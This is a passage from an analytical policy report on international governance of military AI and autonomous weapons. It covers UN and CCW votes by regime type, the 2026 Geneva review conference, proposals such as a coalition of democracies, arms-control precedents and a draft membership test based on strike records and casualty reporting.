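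Exposure can still lead to prevention, and the Dutch reforms are the most promising example. They have already changed how the ministry handles old cases. In March 2023, journalists linked the Netherlands to a 2016 strike in Mosul, and the ministry told parliament that it was investigating. In 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Defence concluded that the target had not been legitimate, that the strike had probably killed seven civilians, and that it owed the families an apology. But that conclusion came ten years after the strike. The Netherlands has not flown a comparable bombing campaign since 2018, so nobody knows whether the new procedures would save lives.

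Such reforms can be short-lived. The American government adopted its 2022 plan because of public exposure, and another elected government dismantled much of it within three years. Reforms seem more likely to survive where a legislature or court can enforce them than where they depend on a minister's goodwill, although a statute did not protect the staff of the American centre.

Targeting software will make strikes harder to investigate unless armed forces keep the right records. Investigators of the Hawija strike needed one video, which took almost ten years to reach them although it was in the archives throughout. To explain a strike that software proposed, investigators would also need the model version, its input data, the ranking it produced and a record of how long an officer spent checking it. Without these records, a government might be unable to explain why a weapon hit a school,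 even if it opened every inquiry that parliament demanded.

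## How democracies and autocracies vote on rules for military AI

A treaty could require armed forces to keep such records or to keep a person in control of each attack. Governments have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014, and their votes are weak evidence of which governments would accept limits in advance.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, has taken up a nonbinding resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Computer Weekly reported that in the earlier committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no, and China, Israel and Turkey were among those that abstained.

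In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The roll call in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024) shows Belarus, North Korea and Russia voting no and the United States voting yes. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations) lists the six as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. In the latest vote, at the committee stage on 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in favour, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

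The vote totals hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but many states changed position. The United States and Burundi went from yes to no, Israel from abstaining to no, and Argentina from yes to abstaining. In the other direction, eight states that had abstained in 2024 neither abstained nor voted no in 2025: Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Syria and Ukraine.

The American reversal matters most. A change in wording may explain part of it, since the 2025 text called for work on a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations", whereas the 2024 text mainly set up consultations. But the United States also voted against a second resolution in 2025, which passed by 167 to 5 and did little more than arrange informal talks on military AI in general. That looks like a broader change of policy under a new president. V-Dem downgraded the country in the same year, so weaker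 constraints on the president may also have contributed, though presidents could already decide UN votes freely before 2025.

A yes vote shows very little about a state's conduct. Of the ten states whose civilian tolls from air and drone strikes are compared earlier, nine voted yes in December 2024, including Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates, and Turkey abstained.

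### How the 2026 review conference ended

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the forum where states could write a treaty. It dates from 1980 and has 128 parties and five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Support for a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from a draft prepared under a Dutch chair. By September 2026 the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, 2026) reports that the parties also agreed on a text defining such weapons that month. In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed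 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The Peruvian diplomat chairing the relevant committee suggested a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. By its midpoint Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* was reporting a clear majority, although Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, which is a looser test. The text then shrank, in steps that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recorded:

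| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
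| Saturday, final | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" to the end, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept it. It also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", a phrase Secretary-General António Guterres had used in his appeal to the conference (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to Løvold, helped weaken the text at earlier stages.

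Experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it is binding. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, which overstates the outcome because either objector can again veto a binding text. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

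The two main objectors, the United States (an electoral democracy) and Russia (an electoral autocracy), made similar legal arguments. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) groups both with Israel as states that think existing law is enough. Russia wants each state to review its own new weapons, and the United States rejects any fixed level of human judgment for all weapons. Both positions leave each government to judge its own weapons. The argument is somewhat more credible coming from the United States, because outsiders can at least read the Pentagon's directive and sue for records.

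### Three summits and an American declaration

Governments have also tried voluntary commitments, mainly through a series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain that the Netherlands began in 2023. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, report that about 60 countries endorsed the closing document at each of the 2023 and 2024 summits. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in early 2026, only 35 did, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

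These documents are easy to sign because they mostly contain commitments such as using AI in line with the law of armed conflict, which states must obey anyway. Far too few countries changed regime type to explain the fall from 60 signatories to 35 in two years. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fall to strain between the United States and its partners, saying that governments unsure of where they stand with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. If so, the number of signatures is better evidence about alliances than about how the signatories are governed.

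The United States launched its own text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is also voluntary. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China, Russia and India had not. Horowitz and Kahn now describe the training and assistance under the declaration as work "previously done" and suggest that the summits take over some of it. The endorsements formally remain in place, but Horowitz and Kahn write that the United States is "stepping back from leadership" on the subject.

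### Which states oppose a binding treaty

A list of governments that reject a binding treaty outright is a better measure than votes on resolutions, because some states that vote for resolutions are being polite and don't want a treaty. *The Political Landscape* (April 2025), a guide based on Automated Decision Research's tracking, counts 129 countries in favour, 54 undecided and 12 opposed: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

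Five of them (Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) had voted for the Assembly's resolution four months earlier, so a state could vote yes and still oppose a treaty.

V-Dem's classification for 2024 lists eight of the 12 as democracies and four (Belarus, India, North Korea and Russia) as autocracies. V-Dem counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies that year. The table uses those totals, counts Fiji as a democracy, and also shows the results with India counted as one. The totals include a few territories without a UN seat and leave out about 20 very small states, which barely affects the shares.

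| | Democracies | Autocracies | Democracies with India | Autocracies without India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed a binding treaty, April 2025 | 8 of 88 (9%) | 4 of 91 (4%) | 9 of 89 (10%) | 3 of 90 (3%) |
| Voted no or abstained, December 2024 | 7 of 88 (8%) | 11 of 91 (12%) | 8 of 89 (9%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Voted no or abstained, December 2025 | 4 of 88 (5%) | 9 of 91 (10%) | 4 of 89 (4%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

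Democracies look about twice as resistant as autocracies on the treaty list and about half as resistant on the 2024 vote. The way India is coded can raise the treaty-list ratio to three to one and nearly close the gap on the 2024 vote. Under every coding, regime type has no consistent effect across the three measures.

Supporters of a treaty are as mixed in regime type as its opponents. Even if every other democracy backed one, along with every small state that V-Dem doesn't score, the 129 supporters would still have to include more than 20 autocracies. Among these autocracies, Egypt was the third country to call for a ban, in 2014, and has since supplied drones to one side in Sudan's civil war. Pakistan, whose army flies armed drones over its own border districts, told the 2026 conference that the meeting's decision on a treaty "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

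### Military power as a rival explanation

Nine of the 12 opponents are among the 15 countries that spent the most on their armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Splitting the treaty list by spending as well as by regime gives this:

| | Democracies opposed | Autocracies opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 largest military spenders | 7 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| All other states | 1 of 78 | 2 of 86 |

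About 60 per cent of the big spenders oppose a treaty, compared with about 2 per cent of everyone else. (The institute has no figure for North Korea, which therefore falls among the smaller spenders.) Regime type makes little difference among the smaller spenders, since almost none of them oppose a treaty. Among the big spenders, democracies oppose one more often, but the comparison is fragile because it includes only five autocracies. Reclassifying India as a democracy would make it 8 of 11 democracies opposed against 1 of 4 autocracies, and counting China as an opponent would make it 7 of 10 against 3 of 5.

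The pattern is similar for possession of nuclear weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states are on the list of opponents. Only six other states are on it, and each of those six is an ally of the United States or Russia.

A separate vote in December 2025 is a useful check because it concerned nuclear command systems, which only nuclear-armed states have. The Assembly demanded human control over these systems, including those that use AI. The text also asked nuclear-armed states to act at once, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine no votes came from nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. France favours a treaty on autonomous weapons, yet it voted with Russia and North Korea. France, the United Kingdom and the United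 States had all said in 2022 that people would keep control of their nuclear weapons, so they may have objected less to the principle than to the Assembly telling them what to do.

Military power doesn't fully explain countries' positions. Germany, France and Italy spend heavily on defence and favour a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, while Estonia has a tiny defence budget and opposes such a treaty.

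### Threats, and the case for a democratic effect

Asif Efrat and Agnes Brender have linked democracy to stronger support for arms control, and the treaty campaign partly supports that link. The seven states that proposed negotiations in October 2026 all hold competitive elections. So do the nine European states that the Lieber Institute names as backers of a two-part treaty, among them Austria, the Netherlands and Norway. But these examples only show who leads the campaign. A democracy may readily support controls on small arms or landmines that its own forces hardly need, and still resist controls on a weapon it is spending billions to develop.

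Tobias Risse's *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (2022) looks at threats instead. To measure support for arms control over time, it codes 1,178 General Assembly resolutions from after the Cold War by whether they strengthen or weaken arms control. Many scholars of international relations expect threatened states to reject limits on weapons. The strategist Colin Gray called this the arms control paradox, because states could then reach agreements only when they didn't need them. Risse argues that a threat also gives states a reason to support arms control, since a treaty would disarm their rival too, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

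He expects an exception when the rival is a major power and the threatened state is not. Suppose a small state would lose 3 points under a treaty by giving up drones it could use to defend itself, and would gain 3 points if a neighbour of similar size did the same. The small state has no reason to object. If the neighbour is a major power that has written exemptions for most of its arsenal into the treaty, the gain falls to 1 point and the small state is better off without it.

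The threat from Russia fits the December 2024 vote fairly well. Six of the 15 abstentions came from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, all of which have reason to fear Russia. V-Dem classifies the first five as democracies and Ukraine as an autocracy. But Finland and Norway, which border Russia, voted yes. By 2025 five of the six had stopped abstaining, although Russia was no less threatening, so something else changed their votes, possibly seeing Russia lead the opposition.

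Risse also argues that states fighting civil wars should be more likely to support limits on conventional weapons, which might make those wars shorter and less deadly. Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso and Sudan all voted yes in 2024, as he would predict. All four had also used drones against rebels in their own countries, and the resolution was non-binding, so it would not have stopped them from flying those drones.

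### China's conditional support

China is the hardest state to classify. It abstained in the 2023 committee vote on autonomous weapons and again in 2024 and 2025, but it neither opposed nor abstained on the general resolution on military AI that Russia and the United States voted against. It endorsed the first summit's document but not the second's or third's. *The Political Landscape* doesn't list it among the opponents of a treaty, because China has said it wants a binding instrument on "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" once states agree on a definition of them.

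The effect of a ban depends on how it defines the weapons. In working papers for the Geneva talks, China has described the weapons it considers unacceptable by five features: they are lethal, they operate without any human intervention, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, a ban would not cover the Molniya drones that Russia used in Zaporizhzhia. Nobody could have called them off, but their makers had fixed in advance the kinds of object they would attack, and they learned nothing in flight. A treaty on those terms would leave China free to build nearly all the autonomous weapons that exist today.

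Support on these conditions has also required little commitment. As long as Russia and the United States can block a protocol by themselves, China and many of the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted can express support for one without ever having to sign it. That position will be harder to maintain in 2027 and 2028 because the parties to the convention, including China, accepted a definition in September 2026, which at least partly meets China's stated condition.

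## Membership rules for coalitions that govern military AI

The Geneva review conference put off any decision on a binding text until 2028 at the earliest. Governments that want rules sooner will have to make them in another group, whose organisers must decide which states may join. They could admit only democracies, or any state whose armed forces meet certain standards of conduct. Governments could also keep working towards a forum that includes nearly every state, or leave the rules to deals between rivals such as the United States and China.

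| Design | Nearest precedent | Best argument | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club of democracies | The 1987 missile-technology agreement, founded by seven democracies | Outsiders can check members' promises most easily | The main rivals stay outside |
| Club open to any state that meets tests of conduct | Landmine and cluster munition treaties | Every state has a reason to improve | Closed states can hide what the tests measure |
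| Near-universal forum | The ban on biological weapons | Rules cover rivals, and the states at risk help to write them | Members settle for weak rules or weak checks |
| Narrow deal between rivals | US-Soviet missile limits | It limits the states that most threaten each other | It leaves out third countries and ends when one side leaves |

### The Dutch minister's dilemma

At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". According to the Reuters report in Dawn, he meant that they want responsible limits on military AI but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use.

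The name comes from game theory. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to limit their autonomous weapons or race ahead, and each scores as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 1 |

Each state gets 1 point more by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point each, although both would get 3 by holding back. A coalition can change this by giving 2 points' worth of chips, intelligence or training to any state that holds back. A state then gets 5 points for holding back and 4 for racing if its rival holds back, or 2 for holding back and 1 for racing if its rival races, so both states hold back.

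If only democracies can earn the reward for restraint, a democracy will hold back while its autocratic rival keeps racing, which is the outcome Brekelmans feared. Denying chips to the rival may weaken it, but if the denial applies however the rival behaves, it gives the rival no reason to change.

Some rules create no dilemma. An army that tests its targeting software gains from the tests even if its enemy runs none, because untested software may hit the wrong target or its own troops. Most of the 20 principles offered in A Coruña were of this kind, including those on risk assessment, training and clear chains of command. The dilemma is sharpest for a rule that a person must approve each attack, since jamming can put an army that keeps such a rule at a disadvantage. In his speech to the summit, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, Brekelmans (2026) praised Ukraine's attack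 of 1 June 2025 on Russian bombers, in which, by his account, 117 drones navigated autonomously and identified their own targets. He then called it unacceptable to entrust life-or-death decisions to machines without proper human control. A coalition would have to decide whether that attack followed its rules.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the best-known proposal for a club of democracies. In its 2024 version, democracies would use a lead in AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out the terms of membership. Members would share advanced chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate AI safety rules, build AI-powered drones and cyber defences together, and reject AI-powered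 repression at home. The coalition would start with democracies with similar values and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards, so membership would come to depend on conduct.

Amodei's main reason is fear of what autocrats could do with the technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Horowitz made a similar point about autocrats and unreliable pilots. Amodei doubts that a country without powerful AI could defend itself against one that had it, because only comparable AI could match its drones or cyberattacks. Each generation of AI helps build the next, so an early leader may be hard to catch. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export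 controls and stopping Chinese firms from training models on the outputs of American ones.

Allies can also share information they would never show a rival, including what went wrong with a weapon. NATO agreed on six principles for responsible military AI in 2021, and Maven has become central to its surveillance work, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Sharing does not always prevent mistakes, since the Dutch bombed Hawija relying on American intelligence that had missed the explosives. NATO also includes Turkey, which no index classes as a democracy, so governments evidently don't need similar constitutions to share military secrets.

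The strongest argument for limiting a coalition to democracies is that outsiders can check a democracy's promises without sending inspectors. Reporters have sued the Pentagon for its files and won, and a Dutch commission eventually obtained the video it sought. Morrow also found that ratifying a treaty was associated with better conduct only among democracies, which supports this argument. However, a coalition that admitted every elected government would include some whose promises nobody can check.

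### Rivals outside, poor records inside

Replying to Amodei, Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that any system for managing serious risks needs verification and legitimacy, and that a closed group has trouble achieving either. Verification requires access to the places where the risks are, including the countries the coalition excludes. Legitimacy requires that states expected to follow the rules help write them, but in Amodei's essay developing countries appear only as recipients of benefits. Ryan instead proposes a UN process open to rivals, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectors.

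The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the plan would be dangerous even if it worked. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that a Western race for a lead virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He compares this to a suicide race because he expects AI that can do nearly all human mental work to arrive before anybody knows how to control it, and both countries would then lose. Amodei also takes loss of control seriously, so they disagree mainly about whether a lead would give democracies time to be careful. Tegmark's argument applies less to the weapons armies use today, which he counts as tools that people can still control.

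*Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a paper by two researchers at Fudan University, points out that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use. It argues that a framework concerned with the safety of humanity would apply the ban everywhere, and that mandatory testing would burden small competitors more than Anthropic. Amodei's proposal may be partly self-interested, and a Chinese university has its own reasons to object, since China is the main target of the export controls he wants. But the paper is right about the ban. Amodei calls such weapons legitimate against foreign adversaries, although he also thinks that certain offensive uses should count as crimes against humanity. His proposal would therefore protect the members' own citizens most firmly, while most people exposed to armed drones live elsewhere.

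A club of democracies would also admit governments with poor records. On V-Dem's classification, its members would include the United States, which has not published its findings on Minab, and Israel, which rejects a UN commission's finding that it committed genocide in Gaza. The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and notes that the American government he wants to arm had just invaded a sovereign country. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that operation, which captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, the American military used Claude, a model made by Amodei's company Anthropic.

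Amodei accepts part of this criticism. Among the actors he fears might misuse AI to seize power, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres. He also says that safeguards are eroding in some democracies. He would arm democracies within limits, and one of his ideas is to give a court or legal panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons.

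A member's regime can also change after it joins. A coalition that used Polity's threshold for democracy would have had to expel the United States in January 2025, while one that used V-Dem's categories would have kept it. Both would have turned away Ukraine, which has more experience with autonomous drones than almost any democracy.

An ally can be unreliable even when its regime type stays the same. On 12 June 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the order covered close allies, many of which were already using one of the models to find weaknesses in critical computer systems. Amodei's coalition depends on members sharing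 AI freely, but the United States, its most powerful member, had withheld it without consulting the others.

### What earlier arms control achieved

Campaigners who want to move negotiations out of the CCW, which decides by consensus, usually cite two treaties. Canada began the process that led to the 1997 landmine ban after CCW talks had failed to produce one, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions about ten years later. Both treaties are open to any state that accepts the rules, whatever its form of government.

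The cluster munition convention has changed its members' conduct but has not ended use by non-members. It has 112 parties, and nobody has confirmed that any of them has used, made or transferred the weapon since joining, according to Mines Action Canada. Together, 42 of them have destroyed 1.49 million munitions. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as confirmed users in 2025 and early 2026, and none of the five is a party. Cluster munitions killed or injured 1,063 people in 2025, the second-highest yearly total on record, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026).

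The landmine ban also apparently helped for two decades to restrain the United States, which never joined it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the United States stopped making the banned mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened that restraint with a memo ordering a new policy that allows the mines to be used anywhere.

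The states that have left the landmine ban treaty are democracies. It had 166 parties before Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes how Russia's neighbours joined one by one, mostly in the 2000s, and began to reconsider after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Since they gave up the ban once they no longer felt fairly safe, a coalition of democracies should expect its most threatened members to leave as well. Landmines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

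The Soviet Union's record suggests that inspection can matter more than regime type. It joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no provision for inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992.

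In 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet, and each side inspected the other's bases and factories until 2001. The Soviet Union was therefore keeping an inspected promise while breaking an uninspected one under the same leader. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia had tested after the inspections stopped. Washington also complained that the treaty did not limit China.

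The comparison has limits. Biological weapons are harder to inspect than missiles, because laboratories that make them can also make vaccines, and the Soviet leadership may have valued the missiles less. Democracies have also resisted inspection. Ryan recalls that in 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the biological weapons ban.

Limits on military AI, like limits on biological weapons, are harder to verify than limits on missiles. An inspector can count launchers, but a drone that waits for its operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Rivals can still make narrow agreements about decisions they both fear. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can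 verify the other's compliance, but both have strong reasons to keep their own nuclear decisions under human control, so the agreement may not need inspectors.

### Middle powers without Washington and Beijing

Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to lead through the summits on responsible military AI. The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain have hosted or co-hosted these summits, so they would be building on their own work. Horowitz and Kahn would keep inviting the United States and China but would worry less about whether the two countries take part. Both sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to South Korea in 2024. At the summits, armed forces would learn how to test and use AI safely, and countries without large AI industries could learn from others.

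Such summits have the advantage of needing nobody's consent, and they deal with practical matters that UN diplomats often neglect. Horowitz and Kahn think armed forces mostly want to know how to use AI safely and effectively. They worry that treaty talks are becoming detached from what armies already do, but acknowledge that going ahead without the great powers could make a broad international consensus less likely.

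Although 85 states attended the summit in A Coruña, RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, later counted only 40 endorsements of the summit's closing document. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, fewer states will sign documents that commit them to more, and this trade-off would remain even if the United States returned.

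Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, summarises five regional consultations that governments held in 2025, from Seoul to Nairobi. Many states preferred to hold talks between governments at the UN rather than elsewhere, and wanted the summits to avoid duplicating UN work. This is the best evidence for the near-universal design, because states should find it easier to accept rules from a forum they regard as their own. But two objectors have just held up everyone else in the UN's treaty forum, and General Assembly resolutions aren't binding.

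Middle powers may have more influence as sellers than as hosts. A group that included Turkey, now the leading seller of armed drones, could attach conditions to exports, as the United States has done. If Turkey were left out, buyers could easily turn to it instead.

### A draft test of conduct

A coalition open to any state that behaves responsibly needs a membership test that outsiders can apply. A simple test could have four requirements. First, the state publishes its rules for autonomous weapons and a summary of the legal review that the law of armed conflict requires for each new weapon. Second, it reports the civilian harm from its strikes and accepts claims from outsiders. Third, someone outside the chain of command investigates serious cases and publishes the findings by a fixed date. Fourth, the armed forces record who approved each strike, what the software proposed and how long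 the person took to decide.

Here is how four states would have fared in late 2026:

| | Netherlands (democracy) | United States (electoral democracy) | Ukraine (electoral autocracy) | China (closed autocracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons rules and reviews | Review results not public | Directive public, review results not | No published rules for drones that choose targets | No formal principles |
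| Casualty reporting | Parliament told within a week of an investigation | Yearly report required, but Somalia tolls stopped in 2025 | No public count of harm from its own drones known | No recent campaign to report |
| Independent investigation | Outside commission on Hawija | Minab findings unpublished | UN monitors admitted | No case to judge |
| Recorded human approval | Logs not public | Logs not public | Missing in at least one test | Unknown |

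None of the four states passes every item on the test. The Netherlands comes closest, though its new procedures are still untried in war. The test is easiest for states that seldom fight, so a coalition that used it to choose members might consist mostly of countries that give up little by behaving well.

American results also depend on the date of the assessment. The United States would have done better in 2023, when it had a working centre for reducing civilian harm. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons, so even the country's best result may change. The coalition would need to reassess members regularly and be willing to suspend a powerful member that failed.

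A membership test could also encourage states to reform. Ukraine fails the first item, but it depends on partners for weapons and money and could publish its rules within months if membership brought better chips. Other gaps would take longer to close. For example, when Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in January 2025, it used a clause that exempts its nationals from war crimes charges at the court for seven years.

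Outsiders have almost no evidence for judging whether China uses military AI responsibly. The Belfer Center notes that the United States, Britain and India have published principles for military AI, while China has only a general position paper, presented at the UN. Citing a Brookings report, Grantland and colleagues write that nobody can assess with high confidence which autonomous weapons China has fielded. The coalition must therefore decide how to treat missing evidence. If it counts missing evidence as a failure, it will exclude most closed states and consist mostly of democracies. If it counts missing evidence as a pass, states will gain by hiding their conduct.

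Casualty reporting raises the same problem, because a state that admits to ten deaths looks worse than one that admits to none. Assessors could compare official counts with independent ones, and pass a state whose highest figure is at least half of the lowest outside estimate. The American count for 2009 to 2015 would fail, since its highest figure, 116, is about 31 per cent of the Bureau's minimum of 380. Nigeria's count for Tudun Biri would pass, as would the American admission about Kabul in 2021. This rule rewards candour, but it works only where an independent count exists.

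Recorded approval is the hardest item to verify. A log can show that an officer clicked a button, but not that the officer thought about the decision. Mark Tsagas warns in *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (The Conversation, 2026) that people may start rubber-stamping decisions as they get used to an AI system. The time spent on each target would give some indication of this, and twenty seconds would be hard to defend.

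Armed forces would not hand live records to a foreign inspector, but they could deposit encrypted logs with a neutral body each day and supply the key only after an alleged unlawful strike. That would stop them from rewriting a record once a strike had become a scandal. They could still leave a strike out of the log, and outsiders would notice only if they already knew the strike had happened.
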